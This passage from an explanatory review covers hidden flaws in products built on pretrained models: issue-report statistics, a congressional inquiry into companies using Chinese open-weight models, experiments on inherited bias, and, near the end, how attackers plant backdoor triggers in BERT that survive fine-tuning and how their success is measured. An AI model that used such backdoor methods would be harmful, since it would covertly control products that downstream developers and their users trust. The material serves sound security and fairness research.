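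They therefore turned to issue reports, the messages on a project's GitHub page in which users and developers describe bugs, ask questions or request features. They began with the PeaTMOSS repositories and kept active, well-maintained Python projects that use pretrained models for their main function. They read 8,373 reports from 31 such projects by hand and judged that 840, or one in ten, concerned a pretrained model. The projects included language software and vision software, such as tools for editing pictures. Some reports contained several problems, and the researchers sorted the 915 problems into seven groups.

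| Kind of problem | Number | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model | 178 | Input in a form that the model does not accept |
| Performance and output quality | 172 | Blank or distorted images |
| Software environment | 118 | Two libraries that need conflicting versions |
| Information and documentation | 115 | A question about how to use one's own model |
| Hardware | 115 | Too little memory |
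| Model files and settings | 111 | A missing weight file |
| Wishes for new functions | 106 | A request to support another model |

Within these groups the researchers distinguished 32 narrower kinds of problem. The most common was poor model output, with 106 cases. None of the 32 specifically covers biased output or planted behaviour. The closest is a group of six problems about access and security, including spam attacks on the server from which people downloaded one project's model.

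This does not show that the models were free of bias or backdoors, because people report only the problems they notice. A blank image is easy to notice, but ordinary users would hardly ever trigger a backdoor, and one user of a support assistant cannot see that it addresses other customers differently. However, Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite an earlier study of Stack Overflow posts about BERT that found fairness problems among the common bugs.

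Only five problems were requests to replace one model with another. In Pliers, a tool that extracts features from text, pictures and sound, a developer wanted to swap BERT for a lighter model called VADER because BERT was slowing the software down. Developers gave cost, speed or newer versions as reasons for the other replacements.

To find out how long such problems last, the researchers compared 401 closed reports about pretrained models with 401 closed reports about other matters from the same 27 projects. Reports about models stayed open for 40 days on average, and the others for 26. The evidence for a real difference is fairly weak, since a result at least this strong would appear by chance about once in 21 attempts if there were none. One model report stayed open for 1,260 days, which adds about three days to the average, but the statistical test ranks reports by how long they stayed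 open and so gives no extra weight to extreme cases.

These figures do not measure how long developers take to repair a faulty model, because the reports include questions and feature requests as well as bugs, and a developer can close a report by refusing the request. The comparison also leaves out reports that were still open. If problems with models are more likely to remain unsolved, the real gap is wider than 14 days.

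Reports about performance and output quality took an average of 79 days, and those about training and evaluating models took 202. One plausible reason is that to correct a model's behaviour, programmers have to collect data and train it further, find another model, or wait for its maker to publish a better one, rather than edit a line of code. The sample is also lopsided, since a single project supplied 239 of the 840 reports about models.

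### Three companies and their Chinese models

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use open-weight models from China. Over the previous seven months, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from three companies and held briefings with them.

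One of the three is Anysphere, which makes Cursor, a program that helps people write code. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported that Anysphere released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The company said that it performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

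Before that disclosure, a customer who read a warning about Kimi K2.5 could not have known from Anysphere's announcement that it might apply to Cursor. The committees argue more generally that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without saying where it came from.

Cursor has since told the committees that it will look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that it cited "geopolitical risk", which is not a fault in the model. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own Grok models, so it may also have a commercial reason to move away from Kimi.

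Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in the customer service agent that it launched in 2025. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight models "full flexibility" (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Airbnb can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own customer conversations.

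Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that DoorDash told the committees it had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Co-founder Andy Fang had already described one use in July 2026, when he wrote that the company's automated code reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. The data-services company HaystackID reports that this pair did better and cost less than DoorDash's existing setup, which used two other Anthropic models, on an in-house test called DashBench. The test measures how well models review code, and DoorDash both designed it and published the result.

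All three companies said that they choose models by performance, cost, speed of response and flexibility. Price is a strong reason to choose Chinese models. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, though the committees did not work out the cost of running the weights on a company's own machines. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a July letter in which the two chairmen accepted that lower cost, customisation and competitive performance can lead companies to adopt Chinese models.

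DoorDash also described its security checks, which go further than most of what the survey respondents reported. The company said it accepts only secure file formats, to guard against malicious code in weight files. It checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anybody alters the file. It treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, including any action the model proposes, and puts several overlapping safeguards around the model.

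These are sensible precautions, but a matching hash shows only that DoorDash has the file it expected. If the maker had trained a backdoor into the weights before publishing them, the file would still match. Distrusting the output offers better protection against this, because a second check might catch a dangerous change that a backdoored code reviewer approved. How well that works depends on the second check, including whether it uses the same model.

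### The committees' security concerns and their critics

The committees' fifth finding is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" on this point. He argues that any AI system, wherever its maker is based, may have security risks that are hard to detect, and that companies should plan for them. He therefore finds DoorDash's answer reassuring.

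The committees' concern has a sound technical basis, because ordinary tests do miss backdoors. But the committees found only that a backdoor is possible, which is true of American models too. To show that Chinese models are more dangerous to build on, they would need either an example of planted behaviour in a model such as Kimi or Qwen, or evidence that Chinese developers are more likely to plant it. They rely mainly on the second, arguing that the developers increasingly answer to Beijing. That is a reason to be suspicious of these models and test them harder, but it does not give companies a flaw to look for and fix.

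Censorship is easier to test. The chairmen wrote in their letter to Airbnb that the models manipulate some answers and suppress others, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. They cited the Select Committee's earlier study of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models NIST, the US standards agency, has also found weaker than American ones on security. A product could inherit this behaviour. For example, a traveller might ask a rental company's assistant whether Taiwan has different entry rules from mainland China and get Beijing's political position instead of a useful answer. A company could write a few hundred such questions and test its assistant in an afternoon. Censorship would matter much less in a product that reviews code.

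The chairmen also worry about data reaching Chinese companies. That can happen when a company calls a model on servers in China. If the company runs the weights on its own computers, data can reach them only if the surrounding software sends it out.

The committees also warn about dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They point out that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that has already downloaded a model can normally keep running it, so the main risk is losing later versions and fixes.

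The most concrete harms in the report come from attackers who use Chinese models and have little to do with flaws that products inherit. The committees write that someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Those attacks would have been possible even if no bank had built a product on DeepSeek.

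Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agrees with the committees. He predicts in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. DoorDash's list of checks suggests that at least one large company does not ignore these issues entirely. The committees' 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and software in a product.

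The committees' first finding, that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used but hard to track, is better supported. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, where 60 percent of American token traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Because this traffic excludes models that companies run themselves, the committees warn that such data could greatly understate how widely the models are used.

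### Answers given to investigators

The three companies are not a representative sample of American businesses. Anysphere and Airbnb came under investigation because their use of Chinese models was already known, and the letter to DoorDash came 25 days after Fang's post. Companies that use the same models without saying so publicly received no letter, and some may do fewer checks than DoorDash, or none.

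A company that answers a congressional inquiry also has an incentive to look careful. Knowingly false statements to such an inquiry can be a crime, so fabrication is unlikely, but a company can describe its best-run system and leave out the others. The committees had an interest too, since both chairmen, who are Republicans, had called the models a threat when they announced the investigation. The chairmen also decided which of the companies' answers to publish.

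The companies have said little publicly that can be compared with the committees' account. When the inquiry reached DoorDash in July, a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the company looked forward to discussing how it uses AI safely and responsibly. After the report came out, Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC, and Cursor, SpaceX and DoorDash did not reply, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

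Few of the developers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey reported inspecting a model directly. They answered in confidence and had little to gain by exaggerating. DoorDash listed several checks, but it had an interest in presenting itself well. Some of the difference probably reflects the resources of a large company with a security team, and some may reflect who was asking.

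## Experiments on bias and errors learned in pretraining

A developer who never examines a base model may still be safe if fine-tuning removes its flaws. Surveys and code searches cannot settle whether it does, but experiments can, because researchers can build the same product twice and change only the starting weights. Image classifiers that start from ImageNet networks keep some of ImageNet's misleading associations, even after training on tens of thousands of new images. In two language tasks, the fine-tuning data explained more of the finished model's bias than the base model did, but the base model's influence reappeared when researchers removed a subject from the fine-tuning data. Pretraining can also help by making a classifier less sensitive to wrong labels and deliberately altered images.

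### Training the same network twice

In the basic experiment, researchers train two networks of the same design on the same data, which give no support for the bias being studied. One network is trained from scratch, starting from random weights, and the other is fine-tuned from pretrained weights. Researchers then test both for the bias. If only the fine-tuned network shows it, the bias must have come from the base model.

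Experimenters test for flaws inherited from pretraining by looking for one particular mistake that the base model is known to make. Comparing total errors with those of a network trained from scratch would reveal little in a case like the steel defect detector. Its builders could have trained a second MobileNetV3-Large from scratch on the same 1,259 pictures and degraded its test images in the same way, but with so few pictures that network would probably have made more mistakes of every kind. The difference in total errors would therefore have been a poor measure of how much of the detector's trouble with degraded images came from ImageNet.

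Clean data are also hard to guarantee. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a curated dataset has incidental properties that come from how people collected it, and that a fine-tuned model can reproduce them on inputs unlike anything in the data. If the downstream data happen to contain the base model's bias, both copies will learn it, and the experiment will show no difference, however biased the base model is.

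### A fence pattern that survives fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a simple classifier why a bias might survive. The classifier multiplies each feature of an input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score $w^\top x$. During fine-tuning, each example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the weights in proportion to

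$$(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Suppose one feature measures how much a picture looks like wire mesh, and no downstream picture contains any mesh. The feature is then zero in every $x_i$, so its weight never changes and keeps its upstream value. If there are fewer training examples than features, some combinations of features always escape in this way.

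Real networks have many layers, and a change made for one feature can disturb another. Salman and colleagues therefore tested the idea on ResNet-18, a common image network, which they had pretrained on ImageNet. They looked for visual cues that belong to one ImageNet category and are easy to paste onto a picture, such as a chain-like pattern for "chainlink fence" and a yellow circle for "tennis ball". They pasted each cue onto all the ImageNet images. As expected, the pattern shifted the network's predictions towards "chainlink fence" and the circle shifted them towards "tennis ball". This is barely a fault in ImageNet, because a picture with a chain-link pattern usually does show a fence.

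The researchers then used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten categories, none of which is a fence or a tennis ball. They adapted the ImageNet network by fixed-feature reuse and by full fine-tuning, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for comparison. They pasted the cue onto every test picture and counted how often each network gave each of the ten answers. The test set has the same number of pictures in each category, so a network unaffected by the cue should spread its answers almost evenly.

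The networks trained from scratch spread their answers almost evenly, but both kinds of adapted network gave one category far more often than the others. CIFAR-10 has no fence category, so the new output layer presumably connected the old fence feature to whichever category it happened to fit. The fence result held on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the tennis ball result held on CIFAR-100 and on datasets of aircraft, birds and scenes. A pasted hat, which pushes ImageNet networks towards "cowboy hat", had the same effect on CIFAR-10.

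Salman and colleagues present these shifts as charts of predicted categories rather than as error rates, so the experiment shows that the cue still affects predictions downstream but not how many extra mistakes a product would make. The pasted cues are also artificial, and a real tennis ball in the corner of a photograph might have a smaller effect.

Salman and colleagues then tested whether better downstream data could remove a bias. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and deliberately exaggerated its tendency to show older men and younger women. One network learned to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women. A second learned the same task on 2,500 of each. The researchers then adapted both networks to new portraits with 2,500 people in each group. The network pretrained on the skewed data remained more sensitive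 to gender, whether its features were kept fixed or the whole network was fine-tuned. Because the comparison included no network trained from scratch, it isolates the effect of one bias in the upstream data rather than the effect of pretraining in general.

Not every study has found such persistent biases. According to a summary in *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), Wang and Russakovsky reported in 2023 that bias in a pretrained vision model affects the finished one only if the fine-tuning data are scarce or biased themselves. The CelebA result may fit this finding, since the balanced data had 10,000 portraits, which may count as scarce, and the upstream skew was unusually strong. The fence result fits less easily, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. But training on those pictures does little to change what a network has already learned about fences, so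 their content may matter more than their number.

*SWiFT* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on a balanced dataset gave inconsistent results, and that re-weighting the data was not enough once a model had learned strong misleading correlations.

### Two language studies that seem to disagree

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues found that reducing bias in a pretrained model helped reduce bias after fine-tuning, but Steed, Panda and colleagues found that it mostly did not. Both teams started from the language model RoBERTa.

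Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, worked on classifiers that detect hate speech. Such classifiers often flag harmless sentences that name a group, such as "I am a Muslim". The researchers first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one set of labelled posts with a penalty for relying on group names. For each group name $w$ in a sentence $x$, they measured its importance $\phi(w,x)$, the change in the model's prediction when they removed the word. Training then minimised

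$$\ell_c + \alpha \sum_{w} \lVert \phi(w,x) \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_c$ is the ordinary classification error, the sum covers the group names in the sentence, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Next they threw away the output layer and fine-tuned the model again on other posts, this time without any penalty. This second step stands for a downstream team that takes no interest in bias.

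In the simplest test, each step used half of one collection of posts from the social network Gab. The table shows results for four versions of the classifier. The bias score uses 77,000 artificial sentences. It is the sum, over all the groups, of the gap between the false-alarm rate for sentences naming that group and the overall rate. The last column is the share of 25,000 harmless newspaper sentences about such groups that the classifier let through.

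| Training of the classifier | Bias score (lower is better) | Harmless sentences let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the second half only | 21.5 | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on both halves, no penalty | 17.7 | 75% |
| Penalty on the first half, none on the second | 10.0 | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on the second half only, with penalty | 4.8 | 84% |

The fair comparison for the upstream remedy is 17.7 against 10.0, because both classifiers saw the same posts. The penalty's effect clearly lasted through the second step, but applying a penalty during downstream training worked much better. On the Gab posts, the upstream remedy hardly changed the difference in false alarms, although Jin and colleagues consider that measure less reliable because it rests on few examples.

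When the two steps used different data, the benefit shrank. With posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront upstream and Gab downstream, the score fell from 20.0 without any upstream step to 14.0 after an upstream step with no penalty, and to 12.2 with the penalty. Most of the improvement came from training on more hate speech, and the additional gain from the penalty is smaller than the spread between runs. In a task that resolves what a pronoun refers to, an upstream step without the remedy increased gender stereotyping, and adding the remedy reversed about half of that increase.

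The upstream remedy had one clear success across datasets. With it, a classifier for toxic posts accepted 81.2 percent of tweets in African American English as harmless, up from 78.8 percent. Two attempts to reduce the bias directly in downstream training lowered that share.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) compared pretrained models with copies of the network trained from scratch, which Jin and colleagues had not done. One task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, and the other was to mark toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. For upstream changes, the researchers added random noise to RoBERTa's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They also used a method that calculates the direction in which the embeddings differ by gender and subtracts it.

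The occupation classifier was biased even though the researchers had removed pronouns from the biographies. It recognised surgeons whose biographies had used "he" 1.3 times as often as those whose biographies had used "she". Subtracting the gender direction reduced the upstream bias as intended, but the ratio stayed about the same. The network trained from scratch had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations (a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained network), so this experiment is little evidence that the bias came from RoBERTa.

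A regression across all these variants supported the same conclusion. A 10 percent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5 percent rise in the ratio of correct answers for women's biographies to those for men's. An upstream change as large as the one the embedding method made for nurses went with a change of only 0.5 percent. The base model mattered more in the toxicity task. A typical difference in its negative associations with a group went with 3.7 percent more false alarms, while a 10 percent rise in toxic mentions of the group in the fine-tuning data went with 6.3 percent more.

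Steed and colleagues qualified that conclusion with another experiment, in which they removed every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. A network trained from scratch on the remaining comments lost its old pattern of bias (the correlation fell to 0.09). The pretrained network kept it (0.93) and rated the word "gay" by itself as toxic. Since the downstream data no longer contained the term, this prejudice must have come from pretraining. Salman and colleagues saw much the same with the fence, where the model also could not learn about the cue from the downstream data.

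These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because the researchers made different changes upstream. Jin and colleagues trained the whole network against the same mistake they later measured, using labelled posts much like the downstream ones. Steed and colleagues altered only the word embeddings, so the remaining layers could still hold the same associations. Steed and colleagues also say their results tend to support Jin and colleagues' method, since both studies show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a base model learned.

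| | Jin and colleagues | Steed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream change | Extra fine-tuning against a known bias | Edited or noisy embeddings, or no pretraining |
| Network trained from scratch | No | Yes |
| Effect of upstream change on downstream bias | Usually a reduction, with exceptions | Little in occupations, modest in toxicity |
| Strongest remedy or influence | Usually the penalty in downstream training | The fine-tuning data |

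Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, but this hardly changed the pretrained model's bias, probably because the wording of the biographies still differed. These experiments all used one model from 2019, mostly to sort text into categories. Steed and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to tasks where a model writes its own sentences, as a support assistant does.

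### Ten assistants built on different image encoders

By 2025 many products combined two pretrained models, an image encoder that turns a picture into numbers and a language model that answers questions about it. Ramos and colleagues tested whether the encoder's social biases reach the finished assistant. They chose ten versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, with similar accuracy but different degrees of bias. They attached each version to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3. They kept the encoder and language model frozen and trained only a small connector between them, on the same data each time.

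The researchers measured bias by gender, skin tone and similar attributes in several ways, both in the encoders and in the assistants built on them, and calculated 28 correlations between the two. None was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), and among 28 tests, one or two p-values that low would be expected by chance. Choosing an encoder by its bias score would apparently not have made the assistant less biased.

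Ramos and colleagues' explanation is that training made the image representations reaching Phi-3 nearly identical. Their average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. Because the language model is frozen, the connector has to convert every encoder's output into the form Phi-3 accepts, which removes most of the differences between the encoders.

The experiment is weaker evidence against inheritance than it may seem. With only ten assistants, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. More importantly, it compares pretrained encoders only with one another. If all ten CLIP encoders associate doctors with men to about the same degree, the assistants could all inherit that association and the correlations would still be near zero. The convergence shows that the assistants resemble each other, but it doesn't rule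 out a bias they all share.

The study also shows that a single bias score reveals little about an encoder. Ramos and colleagues sorted the test pictures into groups such as sports and music. Of 29 CLIP models, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures with guitars, which would matter to a shop that sells instruments.

### Chest X-rays

Labelled scans are scarce, so hospitals have good reason to reuse pretrained models. Sellergren and colleagues built a chest X-ray model by pretraining on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States. A tuberculosis detector built on it did about as well as radiologists after training on only 45 more X-rays. Outsiders could use the model only through an interface that accepted an X-ray and returned a list of features, so they could not retrain the model itself.

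Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined what users of a chest X-ray foundation model would inherit from it. They trained three disease classifiers of different sizes on the model's features, using 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients from the public CheXpert collection. They compared these classifiers with DenseNet-121, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned on the same X-rays.

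The researchers first picked the three directions in which the features varied most and which mainly reflected disease. They then compared how men and women, and patients recorded as Asian, Black and White, were distributed along each direction. The distributions differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons for the X-ray model and in 4 of 12 for DenseNet.

Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that such differences need not harm anyone, since bodies differ. They therefore also measured how well each classifier detected disease, after resampling the test patients to even out race, age and the frequency of disease. They scored each classifier by the share of true cases it found, minus its false alarm rate. All three classifiers built on the X-ray model did worse overall than DenseNet, and their performance varied more between groups. Compared with their own averages over all groups, they were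 10.7 to 11.6 percent worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, and 6.8 to 7.8 percent worse at recognizing X-rays with nothing wrong in women.

These results are good evidence that the finished classifiers were unequal, but weaker evidence of the cause. Glocker and colleagues call the X-ray model potentially unsafe for clinical use. DenseNet was also pretrained, so the study has no network trained from scratch. DenseNet had been fine-tuned while the X-ray model stayed frozen, so some of the gap may come from the freezing rather than from what the X-ray model learned. A hospital that can use the model only through an interface has to keep it frozen anyway. Glocker and colleagues argue that freezing is more likely to carry a base model's biases forward, and doubt that fine-tuning would fully remove them.

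Earlier studies had shown that X-ray classifiers can learn to recognise a hospital's markings instead of the disease. In the preprint *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) tried to follow a possible shortcut of this kind through fine-tuning. They looked for the part responsible in a Google image network pretrained on ImageNet. The network has 144 attention heads, components that determine which parts of the picture it draws on. In 123 of 200 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, one head concentrated on the text in the top left corner rather than the lungs. When the researchers painted over the text with matching tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those 123 images and stayed the same in the others.

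Muhumuza and Kalenzi then fine-tuned all the layers on X-rays. The head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images, and in four new ones. They conclude that fine-tuning may entrench the bias, but the total rose only from 123 to 125 images, which is too little to support that.

It is also unclear whether this behavior affects any diagnosis. Switching the head off in a fine-tuned X-ray classifier changed 10 of 200 predictions, and the changes were no more common in images where the head had attended to the corner. Switching off three such heads changed 20, again with no difference between the two groups of images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi think that other parts of the network hold the same information. A simpler explanation is that the classifier hardly uses the head's output. They could test which explanation is right by altering the hospital's markings on test images and counting the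 changed diagnoses.

Makers of medical models have begun to test for such problems themselves. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) describes training disease classifiers on one group of patients and testing them on others. Most models showed some bias, and the developers rated their own among the least biased. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, had no significant gaps between groups but also had the lowest typical score, so a model can pass this kind of test by performing poorly for every group.

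Testing is still far from universal. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025), a review that covers 34 models for cancer alone, found only six models whose makers had explicitly considered bias when building them. Downstream teams also lack clear advice on how to adapt a medical model fairly. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) notes that the effect of the adaptation method on different patient groups is not well understood.

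### Altered images and wrong labels

A base model can also leave a product open to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. An attacker may be able to find them without access to the product. If a company builds its image search on a public encoder and keeps it frozen, anyone can download the same encoder and look for alterations that cause errors. Those alterations will probably also cause errors in every other product that uses the encoder, though how often depends on what each product does with the encoder's features.

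Error rates measured on finished networks limit how large this risk can be. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) attacked image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The attacks could change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier got wrong.

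| Training of the classifier | CIFAR-10: normal / altered | CIFAR-100: normal / altered |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, ordinary pictures | 4.0% / 100% | 19.0% / 100% |
| From scratch, altered pictures | 12.7% / 54.2% | 40.9% / 75.7% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, both with altered pictures | 12.9% / 42.6% | 40.8% / 66.5% |

These attacks used the finished network. An attacker who has only the base model knows less and should do no better with the same limit on pixel changes, so such an attack should fool the hardened CIFAR-10 classifier on at most about 43 percent of pictures. Stronger attacks on the finished network might raise that upper bound somewhat. For an ordinary classifier, the upper bound is 100 percent, which gives a developer no reassurance. Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure how far below these bounds an attack from the base model would fall. It would probably come closest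 in fixed-feature reuse, where the attacker has everything except the last layer.

The table also shows a benefit of pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a network on small ImageNet pictures that an attack program kept altering during training, then fine-tuned it on altered CIFAR pictures. Fine-tuning took 5 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the network trained from scratch. Errors on altered pictures fell by 11.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while errors on normal pictures stayed about the same. When they trained only the last layer on altered pictures, the classifier still did slightly better under attack than the one trained from scratch, so frozen weights can pass on resistance as well as bias.

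An ordinary base model from a hub offers no such protection. Hendrycks and colleagues found a substantial gain only when the pretraining included attacks of a particular kind. The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier also misclassified about three times as many normal pictures as the ordinary one, so the maker of a steel defect detector would need a strong reason to expect an attacker before accepting such an increase in errors.

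Ordinary pretraining did help with wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced a share of the CIFAR labels with random ones, at 11 levels from none to all, and averaged the error across the levels. On CIFAR-10, the average was 28.7 percent for a network trained from scratch and 15.9 percent for one pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 55.4 and 39.1 percent. The gain on CIFAR-10 remained when the researchers removed the related ImageNet categories and pretrained again, with an average error of 14.5 percent.

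Training for longer could not make up the difference, because a network trained from scratch on damaged labels eventually memorises the mistakes. A pretrained network needs only brief fine-tuning, so it has less time to memorise them. This matters most for teams with little money for careful labelling. The case for a base model is weaker when a team has clean labels and plenty of pictures. As Hendrycks and colleagues recount, He and colleagues had shown in 2018 that networks trained from scratch for long enough matched the accuracy of pretrained ones at several tasks, including one with only a tenth of the usual training data. A team with good data could therefore train its own network and avoid inheriting ImageNet's fences and tennis balls, but it would need more computing.

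## Experiments on flaws planted on purpose

Salman and colleagues' networks picked up their fence bias from ImageNet by accident, but someone who wanted to control other people's products could deliberately plant an association, known as a backdoor, in a base model and choose a cue that nobody would think to test. Researchers have done this to image and language models, then fine-tuned the altered models as an unsuspecting developer would. The finished products mostly worked as well as normal ones, and many still contained the backdoor. One vision backdoor from 2023 largely disappeared once fine-tuning changed the later layers of the base model, but another from 2024 survived 20 passes of training on every layer. In large language models, 250 altered documents in the pretraining text were enough to plant a backdoor. The study did not test whether that backdoor would survive the further training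 that makers normally do before release.

### How the attack works and how researchers measure it

An attacker who publishes a backdoored base model does not know what products will be built on it or what tasks they will perform. The attacker cannot train an ImageNet network to label a steel part "scratches", because the steel detector gets its six labels only when its developers replace the last layer. The attacker therefore has to plant something in the network's internal features and hope that the new layer turns it into a label the attacker wants.

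Researchers judge such an attack by two numbers. Let $f$ be the finished product, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the test inputs, $y_i$ the correct answer for $x_i$, and $y^*$ the answer that the attacker wants. Write $x_i \oplus t$ for the input with the trigger $t$ added. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i \oplus t) = y^*],$$

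where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants both to be high, since a model with poor accuracy will find few users. The success rate needs a baseline. If a sixth of the steel pictures really show scratches, a detector without any backdoor would answer "scratches" for about a sixth of the marked pictures.

A developer can measure accuracy but not the attack's success rate, because she doesn't know the trigger $t$. She is unlikely to guess it, since it could be a rare word, a printed patch or a faint change to every pixel.

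Fine-tuning on clean data might remove the backdoor, because training on a new task often overwrites what a network learned earlier, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But an attacker can choose a trigger that never appears in the downstream data, and the backdoor may then survive, as the fence pattern did. Whether it survives depends on the attack and the fine-tuning.

### Backdoors in BERT

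In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) altered BERT so that a few rare letter combinations would disturb its internal features. For each of ten standard language tasks, they added an output layer and fine-tuned the model on ordinary data. On normal text, eight of the ten products scored within about 1 percent of products built on the unaltered BERT. The question-answering product lost 4 percent, and one that judged whether a sentence follows from another lost 8 percent.

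The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tasks.

| Task | Possible answers | Unaltered BERT, trigger present | Altered BERT, normal text | Altered BERT, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 2 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 51.3 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 2 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 50.5 |
| How does one sentence bear on another? | 3 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 33.0 |
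| Do two sentences mean the same? | 2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 31.6 |

With the trigger present, accuracy on the first three tasks fell to about the level of guessing. On the fourth, the altered model recognised no matching pairs, so it probably gave the same answer every time. An attacker could ruin a spam filter this way, but the filter might then mark everything as spam. Chen and colleagues measured only how far performance fell, not the success rate defined above. They report drops of up to 100 percent, but that figure comes from a grammar task on which guessing scores zero. The trigger word also cut the unaltered model's score on that task from 54 to 32, presumably because a stray word makes a sentence ungrammatical. A second version of the attack barely affected the downstream tasks.

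Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tried to give the attacker some choice over which answer the finished product gives. They planted several triggers in BERT and tied each to a different fixed pattern of internal features. Whenever a trigger dominates a text, the new output layer receives that trigger's pattern and gives the same answer, whatever else the text contains. The attacker learns which answer each trigger produces by trying it on the finished product. With eight triggers, the researchers could reach on average 95 percent of the categories in a news-sorting task with four categories, and 68 percent in a task with nine categories.

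Shen and colleagues usually fine-tuned on 8,000 examples, and accuracy on normal text stayed close to that of a clean model. Because the surrounding text can weaken a trigger's effect, they counted how many insertions it took to change the answer. One was enough for short film-review sentences, but the longest emails took about six, which a reader might notice. When they put one of six triggers at the start of each text, the attack succeeded 78 percent of the time on average, with individual triggers ranging from 60 to 99 percent. A rival attack, NeuBA, succeeded 31 percent of the time in a backdoored model that its developers had uploaded to Hugging Face.

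Shen and colleagues also uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face and reported it, and the hub confirmed the threat. The exercise showed that an altered model could get onto the hub, but not whether anyone would have built a product on it.

### Image networks before and after full fine-tuning

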